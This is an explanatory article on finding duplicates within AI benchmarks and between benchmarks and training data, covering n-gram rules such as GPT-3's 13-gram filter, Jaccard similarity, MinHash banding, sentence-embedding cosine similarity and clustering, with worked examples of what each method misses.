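# Removing duplicates from AI evaluation sets with n-gram overlap and sentence embeddings, and what these methods miss

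## What counts as a duplicate, and where duplicates do harm

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI system can do. GSM8K, for example, consists of math word problems, and MBPP consists of short Python programming tasks. A benchmark item is one question or task, together with its reference answer or the tests that check a solution. A grader marks the system's response to every item, and the benchmark score is the average of those marks, usually a percentage. Developers quote these scores when they release a language model, and readers take them as evidence of a general skill. They expect a model that solves 90% of the benchmark's problems to solve about 90% of other problems of the same kind.

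Duplicates weaken that inference. Benchmark builders therefore look for items that repeat one another, and model developers look for copies of benchmark items in their training data. The two most common tools are n-gram matching, which finds shared runs of consecutive words, and embedding similarity, which turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. The value of a clean result from either tool depends on where the user searched and what they counted as a duplicate.

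### Three places where overlap occurs

Duplicates within a benchmark distort its score by giving repeated questions extra weight. If a 100-item benchmark contains the same question five times, a model that answers it correctly gains five points instead of one.

Repetition also makes a score look more precise than it is. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions, so that the score estimates the model's average over the whole pool. With n independent items, the standard error of that estimate (roughly, its typical distance from the true average) is √(Var(s)/n), where Var(s) is the variance of the item scores. A copy raises n without adding evidence. Miller's correction for related items is

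SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄),

where s̄ is the mean score and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different items in the same group. If the items in a group always succeed or fail together, the group acts as a single observation, and with groups of m items each the true standard error is √m times the naive one. Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each. The standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, a factor of 1.88; perfect agreement among the ten versions would have given a factor of about 3.2. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the factor was 3.05.

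The repetition in MGSM is deliberate, but in other benchmarks it looks accidental. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports near-duplicates in BFCL, a test of how models use software tools, mostly between tasks that the benchmark presents as separate. Builders try to catch such duplicates before release. *Cookie-Bench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for web-page generation, describes a program that merges identical queries, then queries with nearly the same wording, then queries whose similarity exceeds a threshold. Expert reviewers check the remaining queries by hand and keep a few duplicates as controls.

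When two benchmarks share items, their scores are less independent. Miller gives a hypothetical example in which one model beats another on two of three benchmarks. If those two shared most of their items, the second win would add little evidence to the first. Overlap also affects control benchmarks, which researchers use to check whether a gain on one test reflects a broader skill. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, pair MBPP with HumanEval, another set of Python tasks, for this purpose. If the two sets shared items, a narrow gain on those items would raise both scores and look like a broader skill.

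Overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data, known as contamination, undermines the claim that the model had not seen the test. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare it to two students who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through the questions and the other with prior access to the answer key, so that no one can tell them apart by their marks alone.

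Contamination can happen without any intent to cheat. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists sources such as web pages that quote benchmark items, synthetic data built from benchmark problems, and public datasets that happen to include the test portion. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, add that a company may store the questions people send to its model during an evaluation and train a later model on them. They also explain that outsiders can seldom check for overlap because developers now choose their own training data and often keep it private, while other people write the tests. Previously, the designer of an evaluation specified both the training set and the test set.

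Deduplication removes repeated items from a collection, here a benchmark or a group of benchmarks. Decontamination compares a benchmark with training data and removes the matching training documents or test items. The two are easy to confuse because the same software can do both.

Deduplicating a benchmark against itself involves no training data, so it cannot show that a score is uncontaminated. If a builder publishes 1,000 questions with nothing in common and a web crawler copies them into a training corpus the next day, the benchmark still contains no duplicates, but every item in it is contaminated. A private benchmark that asks one question fifty times gives a poor measurement but may be uncontaminated. Checking a new benchmark against older public ones is a somewhat better test for contamination, since those have had time to enter training corpora, but it covers only the part of a corpus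 that came from them.

### Degrees of overlap

Here is an invented test question: "A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 of them. How many rolls are left?" The answer is 18. A training corpus might contain any of these texts.

| Degree | Text in the training data | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 30 of them. How many rolls are left? | Exact duplicate |
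| Small edits | A baker fills six trays with 8 rolls each, and sells 30. How many rolls are left? | Near-duplicate |
| Paraphrase | Each of a baker's 6 trays holds 8 rolls. Once customers have bought 30, what number remains? | Semantic duplicate |
| Translation | Ein Bäcker füllt 6 Bleche mit je 8 Brötchen und verkauft 30 davon. Wie viele Brötchen bleiben übrig? | Semantic duplicate |
| Same template, new numbers | A baker fills 7 trays with 9 rolls each and sells 25 of them. How many rolls are left? | Disputed |
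| More general problem | A baker fills t trays with r rolls each and sells s of them. Give a formula for the number left. | Disputed |
| Different story, same method | A school buys 5 boxes of 12 pencils and hands out 47. How many pencils remain? | Disputed |

An exact duplicate contains the test item verbatim, apart from formatting. A near-duplicate differs from the test item by small edits to wording or layout. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from the test item but learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. Applying this definition requires judging what a model could learn from a text, which is harder than judging how similar two texts look, and other researchers define semantic duplicates differently.

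Researchers disagree about whether even a verbatim copy of a test question counts as contamination if the answer is missing. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes input contamination, where only the question leaked, from input-plus-label contamination, where the answer leaked too. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines contamination as leakage that gives a signal about the correct answer to at least one test item. This definition generally excludes questions without answers, although Palavalli and colleagues expect such text to raise scores anyway and note that some earlier work counts it as contamination.

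Researchers fairly broadly agree that paraphrases and translations of benchmark items count as duplicates. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, argue that both count because training on them can skew the score. Angulo and colleagues reach the same conclusion by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. It would have for the German baker question, since the translator needed the original. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which describes a training corpus in 36 languages, lists paraphrases and translations alongside exact copies as forms of overlap. However, filtering in practice does not always meet this definition. The developers of *K2-Horizon* remove training documents that share word sequences with benchmark items, and acknowledge that this will not find paraphrased or translated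 items.

Researchers disagree about whether an old problem with new numbers counts as a duplicate. Yang and colleagues found a training problem and a test problem in GSM8K that pose the same puzzle about family ages with different names and figures. They suspect that a model trained on such pairs memorises the solution pattern and generalises poorly beyond it, but they leave open how to classify them. Angulo and colleagues put an old template with new content into a separate category, "distributional" contamination, arguing that it changes what the score measures. A model that has learned a template really can solve problems that fit it, though perhaps little else. Palavalli and colleagues would treat practice on similar problems from other sources as ordinary preparation for the task.

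*Arya Forge* (2026), which concerns training data for financial tasks, allows its software to discard a near match only when the financial figures in the two records agree, because in that field a changed value or sign makes a different record. The rule is meant to avoid throwing away useful training examples, so it does not settle whether a near match with different figures would compromise a test.

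Under the functional definition, a text with a more general problem than the test question counts as a duplicate, but one that covers only part of the question does not. Spiesberger and colleagues would count a text that teaches the formula for t trays, since learning it is enough to answer the baker question, but not one that asks only how many rolls fit on 6 trays. Some of their real examples fit this definition only loosely. One MBPP item asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the matching training item asks for the largest sum of any contiguous run in a list of integers. The training problem includes the MBPP problem, but a solver still has to notice that counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the MBPP problem into the training problem.

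A count of duplicates depends most on whether it includes problems that have different stories but the same method. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted 2,350 pairs that they had already confirmed as duplicates, and this form made up 63% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and 43% of those for MBPP. They told the language model that judged the CodeForces pairs to exclude problems that merely share a common technique. Treating problems with the same method as duplicates makes sense for competition problems, where finding the method is most of the work, but it fits the baker question badly. Multiplying and then subtracting solves a great many school exercises, so almost any arithmetic textbook would contain "duplicates" of that question.

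Some definitions are broader. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) counts solution fragments and discussion records that point indirectly to an answer as contamination. *DCR* (2025) counts closely related content. Its example pairs a benchmark sentence stating that Donald Trump is the 47th US president with a training sentence stating that Kamala Harris lost the 2024 election. By that standard, much of what a model needs to know to answer factual questions would be contamination.

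### Precision, recall and the threshold

A detection tool has to turn these degrees into a yes or no. Typically it gives each pair of texts a similarity score and flags pairs that score above a threshold the user picks. To measure how well this works, researchers run the tool on pairs with known labels and count the true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a language model to recognise duplicates of CodeForces problems, using labels from another language model, and published these counts for a test on 512 pairs.

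| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 107 | 21 | 128 |
| Not duplicates | 3 | 381 | 384 |

Precision is the share of flagged pairs that are duplicates, here 107 of 110, or 97%. Recall is the share of duplicates that the tool flagged, here 107 of 128, or 84%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.90. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower figure, so a tool that flagged one true duplicate and missed the other 127 would have perfect precision but an F1 below 0.02.

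Raising the threshold usually improves precision but reduces recall, and lowering it does the reverse. No single setting suits all material. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with embedding similarity on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 57 subjects. A threshold of 0.8 may work for abstract algebra, but it makes rephrased sociology questions hard to find. A threshold of 0.4 produces many false alarms in algebra, because different algebra questions closely resemble one another.

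Precision also depends on how common duplicates are. A quarter of the pairs in the table are duplicates, but in a training corpus the share is tiny. If one pair in 1,000 were a duplicate and the error rates stayed the same, then among 100,000 pairs the tool would find about 84 of the 100 duplicates and raise about 780 false alarms. Precision would drop from 97% to roughly 10%.

The harm from an error depends on the task. A false alarm removes a good question from the evaluation set during deduplication, or a document from the training data during decontamination. A miss leaves the duplicate in place, so anyone who wants to claim that a score is clean needs to know the tool's recall, which is harder to measure than its precision. Reviewers can estimate precision directly by reading the flagged pairs. In a real corpus, nobody knows how many duplicates the tool missed, so researchers estimate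 recall on pairs they have labelled or written themselves, and the estimate holds only for the degrees of overlap in those pairs.

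## How n-gram matching works

N-gram matching looks for copied wording. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and people writing independently seldom produce the same long run. If a training document and a test question share thirteen consecutive words, most likely one copies the other or both copy a third text.

### From text to matches

N-gram matching starts with normalisation, which removes differences that do not matter. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997), describes a parser that reduces each document to a canonical sequence of tokens, so documents that differ only in punctuation, capitalisation or formatting produce the same sequence. Ignoring the wrong differences can create false matches. In an example from *Finding Similar Items*, a textbook chapter on data mining, a program deletes all spaces, so a sentence about a plane ready for "touch down"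 shares nine consecutive letters with one about a quarterback who scored a "touchdown".

The program then splits the text into units and lists every n-gram. The units can be words, characters or tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input). Published values of n are not directly comparable when the units differ, since eight tokens usually cover fewer than eight words. A text of L words contains L − n + 1 word n-grams. The baker question ("A baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each...") has 19 words, so it contains seven 13-grams and twelve 8-grams.

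The program stores the benchmark's n-grams in an index, usually as hashes (short numbers computed from the text), so that it doesn't have to compare every test item with every document. It then reads through the training corpus once and looks up each n-gram in the index. To find duplicates within the benchmark itself, the program indexes all the items and looks for n-grams that occur in more than one.

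*MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May et al., 2025) used a version of this procedure to check a training corpus of 211 billion tokens. It converted the benchmark text to lowercase, removed very common English words, listed the 13-grams and discarded those that came from exam instructions or other boilerplate. It also deleted any n-gram that occurs in the benchmark's own training portion. This prevents false alarms from wording that many benchmark items share, but it also removes from the index any test item that exactly copies one of the benchmark's training items.

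The table applies the procedure to the baker question and some of its variants, counting words after the removal of punctuation.

| Text in the training data | Longest run shared with the test question | Shared 13-gram | Shared 8-gram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copy | 19 words | Yes | Yes |
| Small edits ("six" for "6", "of them" dropped) | 8 words | No | Yes |
| Same template, new numbers | 7 words | No | No |
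| Paraphrase | 2 words | No | No |
| Different story, same method | 2 words | No | No |
| German translation | 1 word (a numeral) | No | No |

A 13-gram test catches only the verbatim copy. An 8-gram test also catches the near-duplicate, whose longest run of words shared with the original is exactly eight. Neither test flags the paraphrase or the question about boxes of pencils, a disputed case, so neither can distinguish between the two.

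Yang and colleagues found a real pair of this kind in MATH, a collection of competition problems with separate training and test portions. The test question is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" and the training question is "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" The answer to both is 81. Each question has nine words, and they share five of their 13 distinct words ("how", "many", "positive", "are" and "11"). They share only one of their 15 distinct bigrams (two-word runs), "how many", and no trigrams. Splitting the hyphenated words adds "digit" to the shared words but still produces no shared trigram.

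A 13-gram test on a nine-word question alone would miss even a verbatim copy, because the question contains no 13-gram. A developer can join each question to its worked solution before matching, but the test would still miss a page that contains only the question.

### Decision rules

Under the strictest common rule, an item counts as contaminated if it shares a single n-gram with any training document. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, used this rule to sort test items.

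Other developers measured how much of an item overlapped with the training data. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes two such rules. For PaLM, Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams appeared in the training data. For Llama 2, Meta counted a token as contaminated if it belonged to a run of more than ten tokens that also appeared in the training data, and scored each item by the share of its tokens that were contaminated. Meta then sorted the items into four groups, from "Clean" to "Dirty".

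Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, proposed a rule that scores only the longest matching run, as a share of the item's length. Their reason is that the other scores add up scraps from unrelated documents. Suppose that a 50-word test question has its first 12 words in one training document and words 31 to 40 in another. The rules then give these results:

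| Rule | Result for the 50-word question |
|---|---|
| Any shared 13-gram | None, so clean |
| Any shared 8-gram | Contaminated |
| Share of 8-grams matched | 8 of 43, or 19%, so clean at a 70% threshold |
| Share of words in a matching 8-gram | 22 of 50, or 44% |
| Longest match | 12 of 50, or 24% |

Some rules allow small mismatches. Meta's procedure for Llama 2 lets a match include up to four tokens that differ. In the baker example, this would extend the match across the change from "6" to "six" and lengthen the shared run from 8 words to 12. It would not extend the match across the missing "of them", because the allowance covers only substitutions, and a deletion shifts all the words that follow. When Singh and colleagues raised the allowance from zero to five tokens, the ranking of items from least to most contaminated stayed almost the same on all 13 benchmarks, with rank correlations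 between 0.978 and 0.997. The inability to handle deletions may explain why the change had so little effect.

Without known labels to compare the rules against, Singh and colleagues assumed that a good rule flags items on which a model scores better than it otherwise would. They tested for such gains with seven models on the 13 benchmarks. They found a statistically significant gain in 54 of the 91 model-benchmark combinations with the longest-match rule, and in 33 to 37 with each of the other three rules. On GSM8K, MBPP and MATH, they found one only with the longest-match rule, but other rules did better on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion. This evidence is indirect because, as they acknowledge, a rule could also do well by flagging items that happen to be easy.

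The share can also be measured against the training document instead of the test item, which gives quite different results. Nguyen and colleagues flag a document if it contains at least three distinct 13-grams from a benchmark and these make up at least 0.1% of the document's distinct 13-grams. A question with 50 words left after common words are removed contains thirty-eight 13-grams. A document with more than 38,000 distinct 13-grams, roughly the length of a short book, could therefore contain the whole question verbatim and not be flagged.

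### Jaccard similarity and MinHash

For comparing whole texts with one another, the usual measure is Jaccard similarity. If A and B are the sets of n-grams in two texts, then

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of n-grams that occur in both divided by the number that occur in either. For the multiples-of-11 pair this gives 5/13, or 0.38, on single words, 1/15, or 0.07, on bigrams, and 0 on trigrams. In this setting n-grams often go by the name of shingles.

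Jaccard similarity works well for comparing two benchmark items, which are usually of similar length, but poorly for finding a short item in a long document. If a 1,000-word web page contains a 50-word question verbatim, the question has 46 5-grams and the page has up to 996, so the similarity is below 0.05. Broder defined a second measure for such cases, containment, which is |A ∩ B| / |A|. It equals 1 here because every 5-gram in the question (A) also appears in the page (B).

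Deduplication by Jaccard similarity can miss overlap that a containment test detects. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish texts from before 1918, reports a deduplication run that removed documents with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 or more. In a containment test afterwards, 180 of 2,944 documents sampled for the evaluation side of the data (about 6%) were still at least half contained in the training side.

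The Polish corpus has 298,102 documents, which form about 44 billion pairs. MinHash finds the similar pairs without computing every similarity. It puts all n-grams into a random order and records the first one that appears in each text, called the text's minhash. *Finding Similar Items* uses the example sets {a, d} and {a, c, d}, whose letters can stand for n-grams. In the order b, e, a, d, c, the first member of both sets is a, so their minhashes match. The minhashes differ only when c comes before both a and d, which happens in a third of all orders. The probability of a match is therefore 2/3, which is also the Jaccard similarity of the two sets.

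For any two sets of n-grams, the probability that their minhashes agree is their Jaccard similarity, J. This is because the minhashes agree exactly when the first n-gram of the union is in the intersection, and each n-gram in the union is equally likely to come first. A program repeats the procedure with k different orders to get a signature of k values for each text, then estimates J as the share of positions at which two signatures agree. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a report on a corpus of Somali web text, gives the standard error of this estimate as √(J(1 − J)/k), which is about 0.06 with 64 values and a true similarity of 0.5.

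Signatures make each comparison cheap but do not reduce the number of pairs. For that, programs use banding, a form of locality-sensitive hashing. They cut each signature into b bands of r values and compare two texts only if at least one whole band is identical. *Towards EnergyGPT* (2025), on a language model for the energy sector, sets out the probability step by step. If two texts have similarity s, a single value agrees with probability s, and all r values in a band agree with probability sʳ. The band differs with probability 1 − sʳ, and all b bands differ with probability (1 − sʳ)ᵇ. The chance that the pair becomes a candidate for comparison is therefore

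P(s) = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ.

With 20 bands of 5 values, P is about 0.9996 for a pair with similarity 0.8 and 0.19 for a pair with similarity 0.4. P falls with more values per band and rises with more bands. The table compares this setting with those of the Somali corpus, the Polish corpus and *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), which concerns multilingual training data.

| Setting | s = 0.4 | s = 0.6 | s = 0.8 |
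|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bands of 5 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.9996 |
| 16 bands of 4 (*SomaliWeb v1*) | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.9998 |
| 14 bands of 8 (*Mix, MinHash, and Match*) | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 8 bands of 8 (*Wieszcz-XIX*) | 0.005 | 0.13 | 0.77 |

These values are calculated from the formula; *SomaliWeb v1* reports a lower figure, 0.984, for its own setting at a similarity of 0.8. All three corpora use 0.8 as the threshold for a duplicate, but they measure similarity on different units (runs of three words, five characters and five words), so a score of 0.8 means something different in each. The setting for the Polish corpus misses almost a quarter of pairs with a similarity of exactly 0.8 and about 1% of those at 0.9.

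After banding, a program checks each candidate pair by computing its exact Jaccard similarity, as for the Somali corpus, or by using the estimate from the signatures. It then groups linked pairs into clusters and keeps one text from each. The check removes false candidates but cannot recover pairs that banding missed. Benchmarks are usually small enough to avoid this loss by computing the exact similarity of every pair. A set of 1,000 items has 499,500 pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle.

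### Why rewording defeats the method

Replacing one word changes every n-gram that contains it, up to n of them. Broder noted that this could make long shingles over-sensitive to small changes. It also means that the number of changes a text needs to escape detection can be calculated exactly.

If someone rewrites a text of L words by replacing single words, and the new words create no accidental matches, then the rewritten text shares no n-gram with the original if and only if every run of n consecutive words contains a replacement. Replacing words n, 2n, 3n and so on achieves this, because it leaves at most n − 1 untouched words in a row. This takes ⌊L/n⌋ replacements (L/n rounded down). Fewer are not enough, because the text contains ⌊L/n⌋ non-overlapping runs of n words, and each needs its own replacement.

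In a 50-word question, replacing three words (the 13th, 26th and 39th) is therefore enough to prevent any 13-gram match, and replacing six can prevent any 8-gram match. In the 19-word baker question, changing "each" to "apiece" is enough at n = 13, because "each" is the ninth word and every 13-gram in the question includes it.

Rules that require a high share of n-grams to match are even easier to escape. The table gives the fewest one-word replacements that let a 50-word question escape each rule.

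| Rule | Replacements needed |
|---|---|
| Any shared 8-gram | 6 |
| Any shared 13-gram | 3 |
| At least 70% of 8-grams shared | 2 |
| Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 on 5-grams | 2 |

In the third row, replacing two well-separated words changes 16 of the 43 8-grams, so 63% still match. In the fourth row, two such replacements leave 36 shared 5-grams out of 56 in the union, a Jaccard similarity of 0.64. Longer texts can have more words replaced and still count as duplicates under the Jaccard rule. A 1,000-word document stays above 0.8 until about 23 words are replaced, so settings that work well for removing copied web pages can fail on shorter benchmark questions.

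Ordinary paraphrase changes far more words than the minimum needed to defeat an n-gram test. Yang and colleagues had a language model reword a GSM8K question about a woman who sells the eggs her ducks lay. The original has 52 words, so five replacements would be enough to defeat their 10-gram test. The reworded version keeps every number and every step of the problem, but the longest sequences it shares with the original are only four words long, such as "muffins for her friends". Any n small enough to catch it would also flag a great deal of unrelated text.

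N-gram matching can also miss duplicates that nobody has tried to disguise. *Wieszcz-XIX* notes that two editions of one book, a clean transcription and a machine-read scan in the old spelling, share few word sequences. Scanning errors and spelling differences interrupt almost every run of matching words.

### Shorter n-grams and false alarms

Under the any-match rule, lowering n keeps every existing match and adds new ones, because two texts that share a 13-gram also share the six 8-grams inside it. Some of the new matches are duplicates with a few edits, and others are just phrases that many people use.

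*Finding Similar Items* recommends making n large enough that any given n-gram is unlikely to appear in any given document. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27⁵, or about 14 million, possible five-character strings, but this count overstates how rare a typical string is because common letters make up most of any text. The chapter therefore suggests counting as if there were only 20 characters, which gives 3.2 million. Words are even more unevenly distributed and follow one another in set patterns, so a phrase like "how many are left" appears in thousands of unrelated exercises.

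Singh and colleagues found that such stock phrases are especially troublesome in math word problems, where a snippet like "a mosaic with chips of" can match by chance. Templates produce longer phrases, such as the eight-word "is to the left of the red ball", which recurs in a set of spatial puzzles and would trigger an 8-gram test on its own.

Multiple-choice formats are another source of accidental overlap. Yang and colleagues show two MMLU algebra questions that each ask whether two statements are true. The statements differ, but both questions have the same four answer options: "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True". The options form an identical run of 12 words when labeled A to D. A 10-gram test would treat the questions as duplicates, and so would a 13-gram test if the layout put the word "Answer" after the last option. Builders can avoid this by matching the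 question without its options. Yang and colleagues also found accidental overlap from long numbers and technical names.

Singh and colleagues found that reducing n from 10 to 8 tokens raised the share of PIQA items with at least one match in the Llama training data from 33.8% to 67.9%. PIQA is a test of everyday physical reasoning. By their test, which looks for an effect on scores, many of the additional items were real contamination, and the same was true on most other benchmarks. They recommend using n = 8 to find possible matches, then discarding trivial ones with a minimum overlap score chosen separately for each model and benchmark. Choosing that minimum requires the model's benchmark scores, which someone deduplicating a new benchmark may not have.

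### GPT-3's filter

Brown and colleagues built a filter that later developers widely copied, and much of its design is an attempt to limit false alarms. They had already removed near-duplicate documents from each training dataset with MinHash, using ten hash functions. The filter then searched the remaining text for material from all the benchmarks in their study, as follows:

1. Convert the text to lowercase, remove punctuation and split it at spaces. Each resulting word is one "gram".
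2. Find every 13-gram that occurs both in a benchmark's test or development set and in the training data.
3. Ignore any 13-gram that occurs in more than 10 training documents.
4. For each remaining match, delete the 13-gram and a 200-character window around it, which splits the document into pieces.
5. Discard pieces shorter than 200 characters.
6. If a document has split into more than 10 pieces, remove it entirely.

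Brown and colleagues first removed a whole document after a single match, but they stopped because this removed too many books. For example, a benchmark built from Wikipedia might include an article that quotes one line of a novel, and the filter would then delete the novel. Cutting out only a window of text around the match keeps the rest of the document. The window also removes nearby text, which may include the rest of a question or its answer.

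The filter in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" ignores any 13-gram found in more than 10 training documents, because inspection showed that most of these matches were common cultural phrases, legal boilerplate and similar text that a model ought to learn. But if more than 10 documents contain a test question, all of the question's 13-grams exceed the limit and the filter leaves every copy in place. It is therefore most likely to miss the questions that people repost most often.

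The recipe is still available in standard software. NVIDIA's *Downstream Task Decontamination*, the manual for one such tool, lists the same five numbers as defaults and describes the window as 200 characters on each side of the match. It warns that a smaller n may increase false positives.

After training, Brown and colleagues used a second procedure to divide each benchmark into "clean" and "dirty" items and compare GPT-3's scores on the two. They labeled an item dirty if any of its n-grams appeared in the training data. For each benchmark, they set n to the fifth-percentile item length, so that about 95% of items were long enough to contain an n-gram. They kept n at 8 or above on all but the synthetic tasks, because shorter n-grams produced spurious matches, and at 13 or below to limit computation.

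This rule produced many false alarms on benchmarks that quote their sources. DROP gives the model a passage and asks questions about it, and 8,898 of its 9,536 items were flagged as dirty. Brown and colleagues checked the matching training documents and found that every one contained the passage but not the questions or answers. SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, had a similar share of dirty items. Having seen a passage in training helps a model little when the test supplies the passage anyway, so these matches are almost no evidence that the score is inflated.

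The second procedure also revealed that the first filter had failed on long documents, such as books, because of a bug. Retraining GPT-3 on corrected data would have cost too much. Several language-modelling benchmarks and the Children's Book Test overlapped almost completely with the training data, so Brown and colleagues left them out of the paper.

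## How sentence-embedding similarity works

N-gram matching doesn't flag the two questions about multiples of 11 as duplicates because they have the same meaning but different wording. Sentence embeddings are meant to catch such duplicates. A language model converts each text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, and texts with similar meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions.

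### From text to vector

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, can score how similar two sentences are. It processes both sentences together, relating every word in one to every word in the other. This setup is called a cross-encoder. It is accurate, but it needs a separate run for every pair. A set of 10,000 sentences has 49,995,000 pairs, and *Sentence-BERT* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) estimates that scoring them all takes about 65 hours on a V100 graphics processor.

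Sentence-BERT encodes each sentence separately, so 10,000 sentences need only 10,000 runs of the model. Encoding them takes about five seconds, and comparing all the vectors takes about a hundredth of a second. The vectors can be reused, so a builder who adds one question to a benchmark has to encode only that question.

To encode a text, BERT first produces a vector for each token, based on the token and the words around it. A pooling step then combines these into a single vector, whose size doesn't depend on the length of the text. Sentence-BERT averages the token vectors by default. Reimers and Gurevych also tried taking the largest value in each position, and using only the output for a special token at the start of the text.

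Pooled vectors from ordinary BERT are poor at this task. On seven sets of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, their average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.55. Averaging GloVe vectors, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, did better at 0.61. BERT therefore needs further training, in which two sentences pass through the same network with the same weights and produce vectors u and v. The training objective depends on the data available:

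- For pairs with a category label, a small classifier receives u, v and the differences |u − v| and predicts the label. The main Sentence-BERT models learned from about a million pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Developers discard the classifier after training.
- For pairs with a similarity rating, training reduces the squared difference between the rating and the cosine similarity of u and v.
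- For triplets, each with an anchor sentence a, a similar sentence p and a dissimilar sentence n, training reduces max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0). This is zero once p is closer to a than n is by at least 1.

With the first objective, the average correlation on the seven sets rose to 0.75. But none of these labels marks two texts as the same exam question. An encoder learns whatever kind of similarity its training pairs contain, which may not be close enough to the kind that matters for finding duplicates in a benchmark.

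Encoding sentences separately also means the model can't compare them word by word. Reimers and Gurevych tested the effect of this on arguments about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty, which count as similar only if they make the same claim for the same reason. Sentence-BERT nearly matched the cross-encoder when the training data covered all three topics, but when the test topic was absent from the training data, its rank correlation was 0.51, compared with 0.57 for the cross-encoder.

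### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Here u · v is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖u‖, the length of u, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the invented vectors a = (1, 2, 2), b = (2, 2, 1) and c = (6, 3, 2) have lengths 3, 3 and 7.

| Pair | Calculation | Cosine similarity |
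|---|---|---|
| a and b | (2 + 4 + 2) / (3 × 3) = 8/9 | 0.89 |
| b and c | (12 + 6 + 2) / (3 × 7) = 20/21 | 0.95 |
| a and c | (6 + 6 + 4) / (3 × 7) = 16/21 | 0.76 |

Similarity depends only on direction, so b and c have the highest similarity even though c is more than twice as long as b. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

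### The deduplication procedure

Hosseini, Sin and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case in *A Benchmark for Long-Form Medical Question Answering*. They collected questions that people had typed into an online medical assistant, removed unsuitable ones, and had 1,298 left to check for duplicates.

The builder must first choose which fields to embed. These questions had no answer options, but those in many benchmarks do, and either including or omitting the options can cause errors. The two MMLU algebra questions with identical "True, True" options would probably look more alike with the options included. If the options are omitted, a question like "Which of the following statements is true?" is identical to every other question with that wording. Adding the reference answer helps separate items that differ only in a number, but makes it harder to match a web page that contains only the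 question. Builders can also embed the fields separately and compare the scores.

Developers next encode every item and find its nearest neighbours. Hosseini and colleagues used an OpenAI encoder that produces 1,024 numbers per text and computed the similarity of every pair, about 842,000 in all. For a training corpus with many millions of documents, developers usually search an approximate index, which is much faster but can miss some neighbours.

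The program then links pairs whose similarity is above a threshold, groups the linked items and keeps one item from each group. Hosseini and colleagues tried several thresholds, read the resulting groups each time, and settled on 0.75. They kept the medoid of each group, which is the member closest to the others overall. This removed 17% of the set, leaving 1,077 questions.

Some deduplication methods described as "semantic" don't use sentence embeddings. The pass that *Cookie-Bench* describes as semantic uses TF-IDF, which represents a text by its words and gives rare words more weight. A paraphrase that uses different words would therefore have a low similarity score with the original.

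### Linked pairs, density clusters and chains

The simplest way to form groups is to put two items together whenever a chain of links connects them. However, a group can then include pairs whose similarity is below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, for example, the invented vector b links to both a and c, so all three form one group, although a and c have a similarity of only 0.76.

Two items can be much less similar to each other than either is to a third. If each has a cosine similarity of exactly t to the third, their similarity to each other can be as low as 2t² − 1, because the two angles can add up. That minimum is 0.28 at a threshold of 0.8 and 0.62 at 0.9, and it doesn't reach 0.8 until the threshold is about 0.95. In a longer chain of matches, the first and last items can be even less similar.

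Here is how a chain might form among medical questions:

- Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?
- Can I take ibuprofen for a headache while pregnant?
- What can I take for a headache while pregnant?

Suppose the first of three questions is similar to the second, and the second is similar to the third, but the first and third ask about different things. If the program keeps only the second question, the benchmark loses two useful items.

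DBSCAN, the density clustering method that Hosseini and colleagues used, starts a group only around an item that has a minimum number of items within a set distance, counting itself. It then extends the group through neighbours that also meet the minimum. With a minimum of one, the result is the same as grouping by links. The minimum was probably one for the medical questions, because 1,077 groups of two or more would have required at least 2,154 questions, and there were only 1,298. In that case, reading the groups by hand was the main protection against chains.

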